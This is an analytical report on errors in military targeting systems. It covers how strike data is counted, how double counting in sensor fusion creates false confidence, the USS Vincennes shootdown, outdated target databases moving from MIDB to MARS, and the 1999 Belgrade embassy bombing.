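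Mission Control's early data left out failed missions. In February 2026 Deputy Defence Minister Yuriy Myronenko said that the system showed all effective missions, more than 2,800 strikes a day, and that the ministry also wanted to see the ineffective ones. He expected full adoption within a month and a half, according to Ukrinform's *Mission Control system records more than 2,800 strikes per day*. Dividing the million targets by the 3 million strike missions would not give a valid success rate, because the two totals cover different periods and the million may include drones shot down on other kinds of mission.

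Unlike the American counts, Delta's are based on individual hits that somebody checks against evidence. UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have shot down* (2026) reports 408,000 Russian drones downed, all recorded on video in Delta and verified by Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation cluster. Ukraine's General Staff publishes estimates of Russian losses from a separate reporting system, and UK Defence Journal's *Ukraine says 260000 Russian drones neutralised this year* (2026) warns against treating the two as equivalent. The ministry also claims that strikes killed or seriously wounded about 193,500 Russian soldiers by August. This figure is a closer measure of military effect than a count of targets, but it doesn't show how many of those strikes would have failed without Delta.

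### Duplicate strikes and friendly fire

A shared map should help units avoid one another. Probasco found that the Scarlet Dragon version of MSS shows friendly forces and targets together and stores assessments of earlier strikes, so an officer can see that a howitzer has already been destroyed or that a friendly platoon has moved next to it.

If five drone crews each pick one of ten reported vehicles at random, without talking to one another, they will hit about four different vehicles on average, because some crews will choose the same one. If each crew marks its choice on a shared map, they can hit five different vehicles. The map helps more when many crews pursue few targets, and less when a commander has already given each crew its own area. Some repeat strikes are deliberate, since the first one may only have damaged the vehicle.

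To measure this gain, an armed force would have to count duplicate strikes and attacks on its own troops before and after it introduced the shared map, and adjust for the amount of fighting. The totals for Iran and Ukraine don't allow that comparison. The word "distinct" in the Iranian figure suggests that officials removed duplicates from the count, but not that fewer duplicates occurred. Protection against friendly fire also depends on up-to-date friendly positions, because an old marker can make a street look empty when a platoon has just entered it.

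Allies gain less if they can't all see the same map. Officials told GAO that even if the United States had data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, it could not put them in one shared network unless they also had an agreement with each other. Some coalitions have got further in exercises. At REPMUS 2025, a NATO exercise, the joint command used Delta as its main control system, Censor.NET reports.

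### When approval or munitions set the pace

Even a real tenfold gain in the speed of one step may barely shorten the whole process. Suppose a headquarters needs 60 minutes to gather data on a target, 20 to identify it, 90 to approve the strike and 30 to get an aircraft there, for a total of 200 minutes. Software that gathers data ten times faster cuts the first step to 6 minutes and the total to 146, which is 27 per cent less. Saving those 54 minutes would hardly matter for a target that must wait up to 48 hours for an urgent vetting vote.

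The step with the least capacity limits the number of strikes per day. If a headquarters can find 300 possible targets a day, approve 60 and supply munitions for 40, it will strike 40. If better software finds 3,000, it will still strike 40, while the number of candidates left without approval rises from 240 a day to 2,940. Faster approval alone wouldn't increase strikes either, because there would still be munitions for only 40.

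The extra detections could let commanders pick the 40 most valuable targets from a longer list, if somebody ranks it well. But a growing queue puts pressure on the people who approve strikes, whose easiest way to speed up is to check less.

The supply data now going into MSS can show planners a munitions shortage earlier, but it can't produce the missing missiles. The war with Iran seems to have exposed this limit. Stanley said the war had shown that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions, Defense One reports.

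### GAO's search for goals and measures

The lack of firm baselines is partly a management problem. GAO examined seven sets of strategies, plans and technical documents, and reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide CJADC2 or track its progress. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed to the programme. Officials from the Air Force and some of the commands said the documents had not changed how they thought about command and control.

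GAO had raised similar concerns in January 2023, when it found that the Pentagon had yet to decide which existing systems would contribute to the programme. The department's early promise to connect "every sensor" to "every shooter" has since lost favour, and a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard it as unrealistic and unhelpful. In October 2024 the Pentagon adopted a list of 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, one of which is to track targets persistently. GAO welcomed the list as a clearer goal, but the Pentagon can't use it to measure progress until somebody specifies how many targets the systems should track, for how long and with what error.

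GAO made three recommendations to the Pentagon: a framework with a way to track progress, a way to share lessons from experiments, and a full assessment of the main obstacles. The Pentagon accepted the last two and partly accepted the first, arguing that its existing process for managing related programmes together would provide the information. GAO replied that this could largely work once the process matured, if it included clear guidance and accurate tracking. In February 2026 GAO's web page for the report still listed all three as open.

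A later audit, GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), found a similar gap in the army's part of the work. The army wants to equip 11 divisions and four corps with a new command network by the end of fiscal year 2032, and it put the cost through fiscal year 2026 at about $3.3 billion. But it had no detailed schedule showing which units would get the network in which year, and no estimate of the total cost. The Pentagon agreed to produce both. After an exercise in early 2026, army testers reported that the network's communications links were resilient and effective, but that the exercise had not stressed them to full capacity. They planned further tests with weak and interrupted connections.

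In October 2026 GAO examined safeguards for military AI at the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, which also oversees MSS. The office had filled three of its ten responsible-AI posts by February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised.

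## How reports are merged and how merging can create false confidence

Suppose there are now four reports of the lorry beside the warehouse, from a drone, a radar, a satellite and a patrol. Data fusion turns them into one estimate in two steps. Association matches reports to objects, and estimation then works out where the object is, what it is and how much confidence the estimate deserves. A mistake in either step can produce a marker that looks better supported than any of the reports behind it.

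### Matching reports to objects

*Geometry Beats Estimated Depth* (2026), a paper on following objects across several cameras, describes a simple form of association. The software merges detections of the same type that lie within a set radius. It then predicts the current position of each existing track and assigns the merged detection to the nearest one, provided the distance is below a limit called a gate. If a track gets no detection, the software moves it along at its last known speed for a few frames before ending it, so the position on the screen during those frames is a guess.

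If each report has a typical error of 10 metres, two reports on the same parked lorry will typically differ by about 14 metres along any one direction. A gate of 42 metres, three times that, rejects only about 0.3 per cent of true matches, but it also accepts a report about a different lorry 30 metres away. A tighter gate prevents some of these false matches but records more single lorries as two. Some trackers instead weight each possible match by its probability, although the estimated position can then fall between two objects that are close together.

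### Combining positions

Once the software has matched the reports, it averages them. Engineers describe the typical error of a report by its standard deviation, σ, and call the square of that number the variance. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one report says nothing about mistakes in the others, and no report leans consistently to one side, the most accurate weighted average gives each report a weight of one over its variance:

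$$\hat{x}=\frac{\sum_i x_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2},\qquad \frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\sum_i\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the position in report $i$ along one direction, such as east to west, $\hat{x}$ is the merged position, and σ is its typical error. A report with a 10-metre error gets four times the weight of one with a 20-metre error. For four independent reports with 10-metre errors, the right-hand formula gives 4/100, or 1/25, so the merged error is 5 metres.

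Extra sensors can help a great deal. *CalibTrack* (2026), a study of pedestrian tracking with several cameras, reports a score out of 100 for how consistently the tracker keeps the right identity on each person. On one set of recordings, the score was about 86 with every camera working, 79 with two removed and 26 with five removed.

Now suppose that only the drone detected the lorry, and that four systems relayed its report. If the software treats the four messages as independent, it still calculates an error of 5 metres. If the drone placed the lorry 10 metres too far east, all four copies contain the same mistake, and so does their average. Across many such cases, a range that should contain the true position 95 per cent of the time would contain it only about 67 per cent of the time. This problem, called double counting, doesn't make the position less accurate, but it makes the stated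 error too small.

The false claim causes the software to give new evidence too little weight. Suppose a second drone, with its own independent 10-metre error, reports the lorry. Its report should count as much as the first drone's, but the software gives the old estimate 80 per cent of the weight and the new report only 20 per cent. A report that could have helped correct a mistake in the marker's position therefore moves it only a fifth of the way towards the new position, instead of half.

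Reports can also share part of an error without being copies. Two drones may use the same faulty map, for example. If σ is the error of each of *n* reports and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma_{\text{average}}^2=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

If four reports each have a 10-metre error and those errors have a correlation of 0.5, the merged error is 7.9 metres, compared with 5 metres if the errors were independent. Merging a thousand such reports would still leave an error of about 7.1 metres, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

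### Combining identities

The same problem affects the label on the marker. Suppose that 10 per cent of vehicles in the area are missile launchers, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that a sensor reports "launcher" four times as often when it sees a launcher as when it sees something else. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 4:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{starting odds}\times 4\times 4\times 4=\frac{64}{9}$$

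Odds of 64 to 9 correspond to a probability of about 88 per cent. If the three reports are copies of one observation, only the first should change the odds, which then become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 per cent.

| Reports of "launcher" | Probability if independent | Probability if all copy one report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 64% | 31% |
| 3 | 88% | 31% |
| 5 | 99% | 31% |

A headquarters that acts on anything above 80 per cent would therefore treat the lorry as a launcher after receiving the same report three times, even though it is still probably not one. People can make the same mistake without software. Three analysts who looked at the same blurred frames do not provide three independent identifications, particularly if the second and third knew what the first had concluded.

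### How a network repeats its own reports

In a shared system, each site usually sends its neighbours merged estimates as well as raw observations. *Low-Dimensional Topology of Information Fusion* (2014) describes sites that combine measurements from their own sensors with information from neighbours. In a large network, calculating how much these inputs depend on one another is often impractical. A textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), lists three common reasons for such dependence: the inputs share some of the same random disturbances, they reuse the same map or starting estimate, or one already includes measurements from the other.

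Two headquarters can quickly create false confidence by passing the same report back and forth. Suppose an army corps has one report on a parked lorry, with a 10-metre error, and an allied headquarters has none. The corps sends its estimate to the ally, and the ally sends it back. If the corps adds the returned estimate as new evidence, its claimed error falls to 7.1 metres. If both sites keep exchanging estimates and adding whatever they receive, the corps claims an error of 4.5 metres after the second round trip and 2.8 metres after the third, although nobody has looked at the lorry again.

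The mistake in this exchange lies in the rule for adding an incoming estimate, which assumes that the sender learned something the receiver didn't already know. Each site met the usual standards of staff work by passing on its best current estimate.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to track provenance. Each observation gets a unique identifier at the sensor, and every merged estimate carries the identifiers of the observations inside it. A site that receives an identifier it has already counted can ignore the duplicate. This works well if the identifiers stay attached, but a secrecy gateway may strip them out, an older message format may have no field for them, and a clerk who retypes a report may create a new one. The list of identifiers also grows with each merger. Identifiers also don't reveal shared errors, since two frames that a camera took a second apart can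 have different identifiers but nearly the same error.

A second approach is to remove shared information before merging. If two estimates overlap and the software knows by how much, it can subtract the overlap:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_A^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_B^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{shared}}^2}$$

Suppose the corps and the ally have each merged four independent reports with 10-metre errors, and two of those reports are common to both. Each site correctly calculates an error of 5 metres. Simple addition would count eight reports and give 3.5 metres, while the formula counts the six different ones and gives 4.1. To use the formula, each site has to keep a record of what it has exchanged. That is easy if only one route connects any two sites, but hard if the same report can arrive by several routes. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends that, where possible, sites exchange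 the difference between each new measurement and what they expected, instead of the whole estimate. Those differences are closer to independent.

When nobody knows the overlap, engineers can use covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann developed in the 1990s. A covariance matrix, $P$, describes the uncertainty of an estimate in several directions at once. For estimates A and B, the method chooses a number ω between 0 and 1 and calculates

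$$P_C^{-1}=\omega P_A^{-1}+(1-\omega)P_B^{-1}$$

$$\hat{x}_C=P_C\left[\omega P_A^{-1}\hat{x}_A+(1-\omega)P_B^{-1}\hat{x}_B\right]$$

Ordinary fusion adds the two inverse covariance matrices in full, while covariance intersection weights them by ω and 1 − ω, so merging an estimate with its own copy leaves the claimed error unchanged. In the loop between the corps and the ally, the claimed error would stay at 10 metres however many times they exchanged the report. *State Estimation* (2026) notes that the guarantee against overconfidence holds for any ω between 0 and 1. Software normally picks the value that gives the smallest claimed uncertainty. But the guarantee holds only if the claimed errors of the inputs are not already too small. If A's claimed error is 5 metres when its real error is 10, covariance intersection cannot detect the discrepancy.

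The method avoids false confidence by treating all the information as if it might overlap completely, so it overstates the error when reports are independent. Along a single direction, its estimated error is never smaller than that of the better input. Merging four independent reports with 10-metre errors still gives an estimated error of 10 metres, when 5 would be justified. If two independent reports have errors of 10 and 20 metres, the method keeps the better one, whereas ordinary fusion would correctly give 8.9 metres.

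Covariance intersection does better when the sources have different strengths. Suppose one radar is accurate to 10 metres east to west but only to 100 metres north to south, and another radar is the reverse. Covariance intersection gives about 14 metres in both directions, which is far better overall than either radar alone. Ordinary fusion would give about 10 metres if the radars' errors are independent. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) presents a similar two-dimensional example, in which the cautious estimate is deliberately broader than the one that assumes independence.

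For identities, the equivalent rule divides the weight among the reports in the same way. Three reports of "launcher" would then justify only 31 per cent confidence, even if the sensors were independent and the correct figure was 88 per cent. That could mean failing to act on a real launcher, so using the cautious rule everywhere would also be a mistake. *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise. The method uses what engineers know about shared errors, such as the effect of a target's unpredictable movements on every observer's estimate, and keeps its guarantee where the relationship is unknown. A sensible military design might use ordinary fusion for sensors that one headquarters understands well and a cautious rule for estimates from elsewhere. Public accounts of MSS and Delta don't specify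 which rules those systems use.

Staff can also check the merged position against the true one, which they know in an exercise but seldom in combat. In the relayed drone example, the squared errors would average four times the claimed variance, a clear sign of overconfidence. Another test compares each new report with the position the software expected. Genuine reports with 10-metre errors should disagree by several metres, so four that agree perfectly are more likely to be copies than unusually good observations.

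### Reports about different objects

None of these remedies helps if the software has matched the wrong reports. Suppose two lorries stand 30 metres apart, and each has one accurate report with a stated error of 10 metres. The 42-metre gate allows a match, so the software merges the reports into a single lorry halfway between the two, 15 metres from either. The merged record gives a position error of 7.1 metres, although there is no lorry at that point. If one report identified a launcher and the other a lorry with a red cross, the merged record may also attach the launcher label to the red-cross lorry's movements. A correct match can still carry forward old information, and a correction may reach some sites late, but the reports at least concern the same object.

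Double counting makes such mistakes more likely. If the software wrongly calculates an existing track's error as 5 metres, it narrows the gate from 42 metres to about 34. The real scatter hasn't changed, so the software rejects about 1.8 per cent of true matches instead of 0.3 per cent. Some of those rejected reports become new tracks, so one lorry appears as two.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, describes one clear case of wrong association, involving an identification signal, and contains evidence of a possible second one, involving a track number.

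Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code. The airliner sent a code in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use. The ship's intelligence associated code 1100 in the military Mode II with Iranian F-14 fighters. According to the inquiry, an operator selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the airliner, but his device kept reading codes from the airfield, which military aircraft also used. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day. He probably received the code of a military aircraft on the ground and reported a possible F-14.

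The ship's Aegis combat system never attached the military code to the airliner's track. The mistake spread by voice, and a crew member then labeled the track an F-14 on the large display. The task force commander received the identification but had no usable live data link to check it. Twenty-five minutes after the missiles hit, the Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14, and within minutes the commander's staff repeated this in their own message. Someone reading both messages could have thought they came from two independent sources.

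The track number is harder to assess. The Vincennes tracked the airliner as 4131 in its own system but first reported it to other units over its data link as 4474. One crew member recalled that the number changed to 4131 when the airliner was still more than 30 nautical miles away. About two minutes before the ship fired, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got data on an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. The airliner was then between 20 and 30 nautical miles away and flying much slower. Anyone still using 4474 by then would have read data on the wrong aircraft.

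It is uncertain whether that happened at the moment that mattered. Just before the captain fired, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's recordings show that it climbed throughout. Captain Will Rogers later argued that confused track numbers explained the difference. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) compared the recorded data with the crew's recollections and found support for his account. According to the theory, as explained in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992), the track numbers of the airliner and a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft were swapped, and the crew mistook the A-6's descent for the airliner's. Rogers said investigators heard about this, but Roberts found no sign that they had fully included it in their report.

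*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account from the US Navy's history office, presents the confusion as fact. In this account, Rogers asked about track 4474 and was correctly told that it was descending at 450 knots, but the number now belonged to a different aircraft. The public version of the official report, which has many deletions, doesn't record this exchange. It concludes that no "track crossover" occurred on the data link, because no two aircraft had the number 4131 at the same time. That doesn't settle the question, since it doesn't cover the use of 4474 for two aircraft in succession.

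The speeds give the theory some support. Several crew members remembered the approaching aircraft at 445 or 450 knots, close to the distant aircraft's 448, while the recordings never put the airliner above about 385 before the missiles hit. The timing counts against the theory. Track 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, probably before most of the reports of descent or just as they began. The inquiry also offers other explanations. An operator may have read out distances that others took for altitudes or, under stress, may have seen what he expected to see. Several men remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Roberts and Dotterway (1995), in *The vincennes incident*, later treated the exchanged numbers as only one possible explanation. As late as 2009, the leader of the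 inquiry's Aegis data analysis gave a talk to counter "myths" about the case, according to Johns Hopkins APL (2009).

Many of the other causes didn't involve association. The U.S. Department of Defense report describes a gun battle with Iranian boats in which one of the ship's guns jammed and loose equipment fell as the ship turned sharply at 30 knots. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and the airliner was 27 minutes late and didn't answer radio warnings. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed on the claim of a descent without checking the altitude on the console in front of him.

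Senior officers disagreed about which errors mattered most. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe noted that three other crew members had supported that report, but that it was unclear whether they had reached the conclusion independently. The inquiry found that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system. The system correctly recorded the climb and the civilian code, but people attached the wrong label to the track, so this isn't a simple case of software merging reports badly.

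To address this, the inquiry recommended that the navy look for a way to make the code reader follow a selected aircraft automatically, and that it consider showing altitude on the large display, which could not then show it in real time.

### Detectors that overstate their confidence

Crowe also pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Modern detection software does try to identify types, and a fusion program may treat its scores as probabilities. If the scores are too high, merging compounds the error. Suppose that launchers and ordinary lorries are equally common and that two independent detectors each give a vehicle a 0.9 score for "launcher". A program that treats those scores as probabilities will calculate an almost 99 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher. If detections with that score are right only 60 per cent of the time, the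 true chance is about 69 per cent.

One remedy is calibration, which means checking the scores against known examples and converting them into realistic probabilities before merging. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) does this for a camera and a laser scanner, because a detector may perform differently at night or at long range. It then multiplies the evidence from both sensors, assuming that their errors are independent once you know whether an object is present. That assumption may be reasonable in ordinary traffic, but a decoy that looks right to a camera and has the right shape for a laser would fool both, and calibrating each sensor separately wouldn't reveal that their errors are linked.

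Bad scores can affect association as well. *SODA-CitrON* (2026), a method for locating stationary objects with several kinds of sensor, gives more weight to confident detections. It performed better than the alternatives in a test the paper calls "somewhat curated". It could create an object from a single detection if the confidence was high enough, while a competing method needed three. Requiring three detections protects against one overconfident detection, but not against three copies of it, and it delays the response to a real object.

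In *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), fusion reduced missed detections, and the tracker could keep following an object on radar when the camera failed. But in one case, a false radar detection became a false person in the merged output. A system that accepts an object from either sensor will miss fewer real objects, but it will also accept false detections from both.

All of these studies concern civilian or general-purpose tracking, and none measures how MSS or Delta performs, but they suggest a useful test. *CalibTrack* sorts detections into five groups by confidence and compares the actual position errors in each group with the stated ones. Its score should average 2 for positions in two dimensions, and a higher score means overconfidence. For the drone report that four systems relayed, the score would average 8. Separate groups matter because a detector could overstate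 its errors for faint objects and understate them for clear ones, yet still appear well calibrated on average.

*ModTrack* (2026) uses a closely related test, but only after matching each track to a real object within one metre. A track 15 metres from anything real, like the false lorry between the two real ones, therefore doesn't count towards the result. A tracker could pass this test of its stated errors while making serious mistakes in association, so testers would also have to count the tracks and real objects left unmatched.

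## How outdated records persist and copied errors spread

The record of a building stays on the map until somebody changes it, even if the building now serves another purpose, whereas the track of a moving lorry ends soon after the sensors lose it. In the American system, each potential target has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and agencies and commands maintain the intelligence for the numbers assigned to them, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. In the earlier example, the record of the invented Northfield fuel depot dates from March 2011, and the responsible office last revalidated it in June 2024. If the office had found the depot closed then, it could have proposed deleting the record.

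Now suppose the owner sells the depot in 2025 and the buyer opens a market there. The record is wrong from that day until someone notices the change and tells the responsible office, and the office enters it. In May 1999, three days after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, intelligence officials explained at a background briefing how this process can fail. Sometimes nobody sends a report, they said, and sometimes a report arrives but nobody enters it quickly enough (Department of Defense, *Transcript*, 1999). When a journalist asked who should have reported that the embassy had moved, one official answered, "Anybody." In practice, that makes it easy for each agency to leave the job to another.

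### Why fixed sites go stale

An analyst can open or edit a record without checking it. If someone corrects the spelling of the "Northfield" depot in 2026, software that keeps a single "last updated" date will show 2026, although nobody has looked at the site since 2024. Separate dates for edits and revalidation solve that problem, but a revalidation may cover only part of the record. A new satellite picture could confirm the depot's outline without showing what is in the tanks. At the Belgrade briefing, officials said that an imagery analyst would have found the building's outline accurate, and that nothing visible marked it as an embassy. A more useful record would date each important field separately, so that a planner could see "position confirmed 2024, function confirmed 2011".

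Satellites and analysts also have limited time, so they check the most dangerous objects first. Before the 2026 war with Iran, analysts reportedly updated records of mobile and higher-threat sites but left fixed ones largely unverified (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, citing CNN). Checking missile launchers first makes sense because they can leave within the hour, but a fixed building can still change its use, and a school or clinic poses no threat that would give it priority.

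Neglected records eventually have to be updated in a rush. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that some American targeting data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s, and that intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. From 2017 intelligence agencies did the same for several thousand targets in North Korea, and took more than a year to update the critical information.

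Two months before the embassy bombing, CIA director George Tenet wrote in a secret document that the military needed databases it could use every day, instead of ones that analysts updated when a major crisis hit (Hess, 2000, *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures*). After the bombing, he told Congress that database work was often the first thing cut when resources were tight, and that people widely saw it as "low visibility, unrewarding, and unappreciated" (CIA, 1999, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*). He blamed how managers used their resources more than how much they had.

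### A simple model of ageing

If a fixed share *r* of correct records goes out of date each year, the share that is wrong *t* years after the last check is

$$P(\text{outdated})=1-e^{-rt}$$

The exponential appears because only correct records can become wrong, so their number shrinks by the same proportion each year. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, about 49 of 1,000 records are wrong after five years without checks. The table gives the number wrong out of 1,000 for three invented rates.

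| Share changing use each year | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (say, runways) | 2 | 10 | 20 | 39 |
| 1% | 10 | 49 | 95 | 181 |
| 3% (say, rented offices) | 30 | 139 | 259 | 451 |

An error rate of about 5 per cent is much worse in a strike list than in a reference work. If staff pick 100 targets from these five-year-old records, about five will be wrong on average, and the chance that all 100 are right is less than 1 per cent.

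Regular checking limits the number of wrong records in the model. If the office rechecks every record once in five years and spreads the work evenly, about 25 of 1,000 will be wrong at any time when the rate is 1 per cent. Annual checks would reduce that to five but require five times the work.

Real changes are less regular than those in the model. When an army closes a base, dozens of buildings may change use in the same month, and a war can move civilians into places that none used before. The model also depends on every record having been right at its last check. An armed force could estimate how quickly its own records become outdated by rechecking a random sample. If 20 of 400 five-year-old records were wrong, the rate would be about 1 per cent a year. A sample of records that somebody already doubted would give too high a figure.

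### From MIDB to MARS

In 2018 the DIA began work on the cloud-based Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS) to replace MIDB, which dates from the 1980s or 1990s, depending on the account. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who then led the agency, compared an MIDB record to a satellite photo with an Excel spreadsheet beside it, according to Breaking Defense's *Getting to MARS* (2023). Terry Busch, the MARS programme manager, gave C4ISRNET the example of a factory, which is a spreadsheet entry in the old database. MARS should let an analyst ask why the factory has made nothing for six months.

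MARS mostly finds and sorts information for analysts. It searches many repositories at once, adds purchased and open-source data to a map, and sends analysts what Berrier called "alarms and tippers" when something may have changed. It was also designed to avoid some copying. *4 big problems the intelligence community faces moving to a new data* (Strout, 2019) describes plans for MARS to index pictures and video held by other agencies and link users to the originals.

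People still have to decide whether to trust a source and whether a change at a site alters its function. Kathy Bukolt, who leads the programme office, said in SIGNAL Media's *DIA Developing Order of Battle Capability for Space* that analysts must constantly review their sources. The DIA told companies in 2019 that its analysts would not accept a "black box", so suppliers would have to explain how their software reached a conclusion. It is unclear from these accounts whether MARS can ever change a building's recorded function without an analyst's approval.

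The schedule for MARS has slipped repeatedly. In 2023 Berrier expected a first usable version in spring 2024 and full operation in 2025. The first version arrived in March 2024, but that October the DIA expected full operation about a year later than planned, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024). MARS was then available only in certain places and awaited approval for the secret network. Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* later reported a target of early 2026, with MIDB to retire afterwards.

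The Los Angeles Times reported that MIDB and MARS were both in use in June 2026, that the full switch to MARS was years behind schedule, and that targeting doctrine revised in April still treated MIDB as authoritative. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's August account of a defence intelligence conference, *The USA is building a digital intelligence network capable of staying ahead*, calls MARS the primary source of data on foreign forces. Both descriptions could be right if analysts do their research in MARS while target lists still depend on MIDB.

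Part of the delay was foreseeable. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) found that MIDB couldn't meet current needs, but also that MARS had to take in signals, text and imagery, which no single data model can handle. Busch had counted 1,300 data standards in the Defense Department. He also warned that some older military systems would be unable to use MARS and would still need MIDB, so the agency could not turn MIDB off "for the foreseeable future". Corrections have to reach both databases as long as both are running.

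By Berrier's description, MARS takes in everything from MIDB before adding other sources, so outdated or incorrect entries carry over unless someone catches them during the transfer. According to CNN's sources, cited in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, outdated intelligence behind the first strikes on Iran came from both databases.

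### How one error becomes many

Hundreds of other applications depend on MIDB's data, according to OODA Loop's *Updating Defense Intelligence Agency's Data Base*, a commentary by a retired naval officer. Some presumably look up the current record each time, while others may keep a copy that they refresh at intervals. People also export records into slides, spreadsheets and target folders that don't update. When the responsible office changes the Northfield record from fuel depot to market, the first group of applications shows the correction immediately and the second shows it after the next refresh, but an exported slide still shows a fuel depot.

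When a record has many copies, even a reliable correction process is likely to leave some of them wrong. Suppose 200 systems hold the depot's record, and each has a 99 per cent chance of applying a correction, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 apply it is only 13 per cent. A failed connection can also leave two sites with different versions. A missed copy can even undo the correction, for example if an analyst notices that two systems disagree and changes the correct record to match the outdated one. Correcting the record also doesn't change conclusions that people have already drawn from it. An estimate that the enemy has 12 fuel depots in the region remains one too high until somebody recalculates it.

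In a real case Bukolt described, analysts noticed that information about two facilities didn't match, traced the mismatch to a faulty source, and found that the mistake had spread to hundreds of records. With MARS they corrected the records 21 hours faster than they could have in MIDB. She could not say how the error had entered MIDB or how long it had been there. MARS saved time on the repair, which began only because two records disagreed. If the source had been wrong in the same way about both facilities, the records would have matched and analysts would not have had that reason to check them.

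Information can also fail to reach the authoritative database at all. The Los Angeles Times found that at least two tools American analysts use to write remarks about imagery have historically not been connected to that database, and a 2019 remark about the school in Minab stayed in such a tool. The doctrine revised in April 2026 calls for the whole targeting enterprise to share standard data and "not rely on local databases", but it also says that "no single interoperable solution has emerged".

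### Belgrade, 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured 20 embassy staff. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency some 300 metres away, according to *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), the findings that a senior American diplomat presented to the Chinese government. A new error about the procurement agency and an old one about the embassy both contributed to the strike.

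The CIA knew the agency's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but had no map that showed the building. An intelligence officer took three landmarks with known addresses about a mile to the east, including two hotels, and drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti. He wrongly assumed that house numbers ran the same way on parallel streets. Soldiers use this kind of method to find a rough position in the field. The CIA reviewed the target at three meetings without discussing how he had located it, and the file that went to the military contained no warning, according to the CIA.

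The embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still gave the old address, about four miles away. American officials had visited the new building, and its address was in the phone book. At the briefing three days after the bombing, officials said a search of their messages had found no report of the move. Investigators later found a 1997 message that gave the correct address in passing, but nobody had entered it in the databases.

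Before the strike, staff checked several databases for protected sites near the location. Pickering explained that the target database and the "no-hit" list did not have independent origins, so the old address was in both. Suppose each of three databases has a 10 per cent chance of missing an embassy's move. All three will miss it about once in 1,000 cases if different people maintain them from different sources, but once in ten if two are copies of the third.

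Another check was circular because the US European Command compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those that a mapping analyst had put into the database. The comparison could catch a typing mistake but could not show that the coordinates belonged to the wrong building. Tenet told Congress that this check left the system open to "a single point of data base failure".

The only doubt about the location came from an intelligence officer who learned of the target by chance and remembered reading, a few years earlier, that the procurement agency was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples. That evening he found evidence that supported him, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on. On 7 May he learned that the building was on that night's list. He still did not know it was an embassy when he reached someone in Naples, and by then the bomber was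 already on its way.

In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999), then deputy defence secretary, testified that the embassy bombing was the only such misidentification among 900 targets, and that the system for locating targets appeared to have worked for 99.9 per cent of them. That rate doesn't measure how accurate the no-strike records were. An outdated entry for an embassy does harm only if someone also targets the new building by mistake, so hundreds of wrong entries could have gone unnoticed. Hamre called the no-strike system inadequate because its databases were out of date. He had also not yet established whether human or mechanical error had caused 14 of the campaign's 30 cases of unintended damage.

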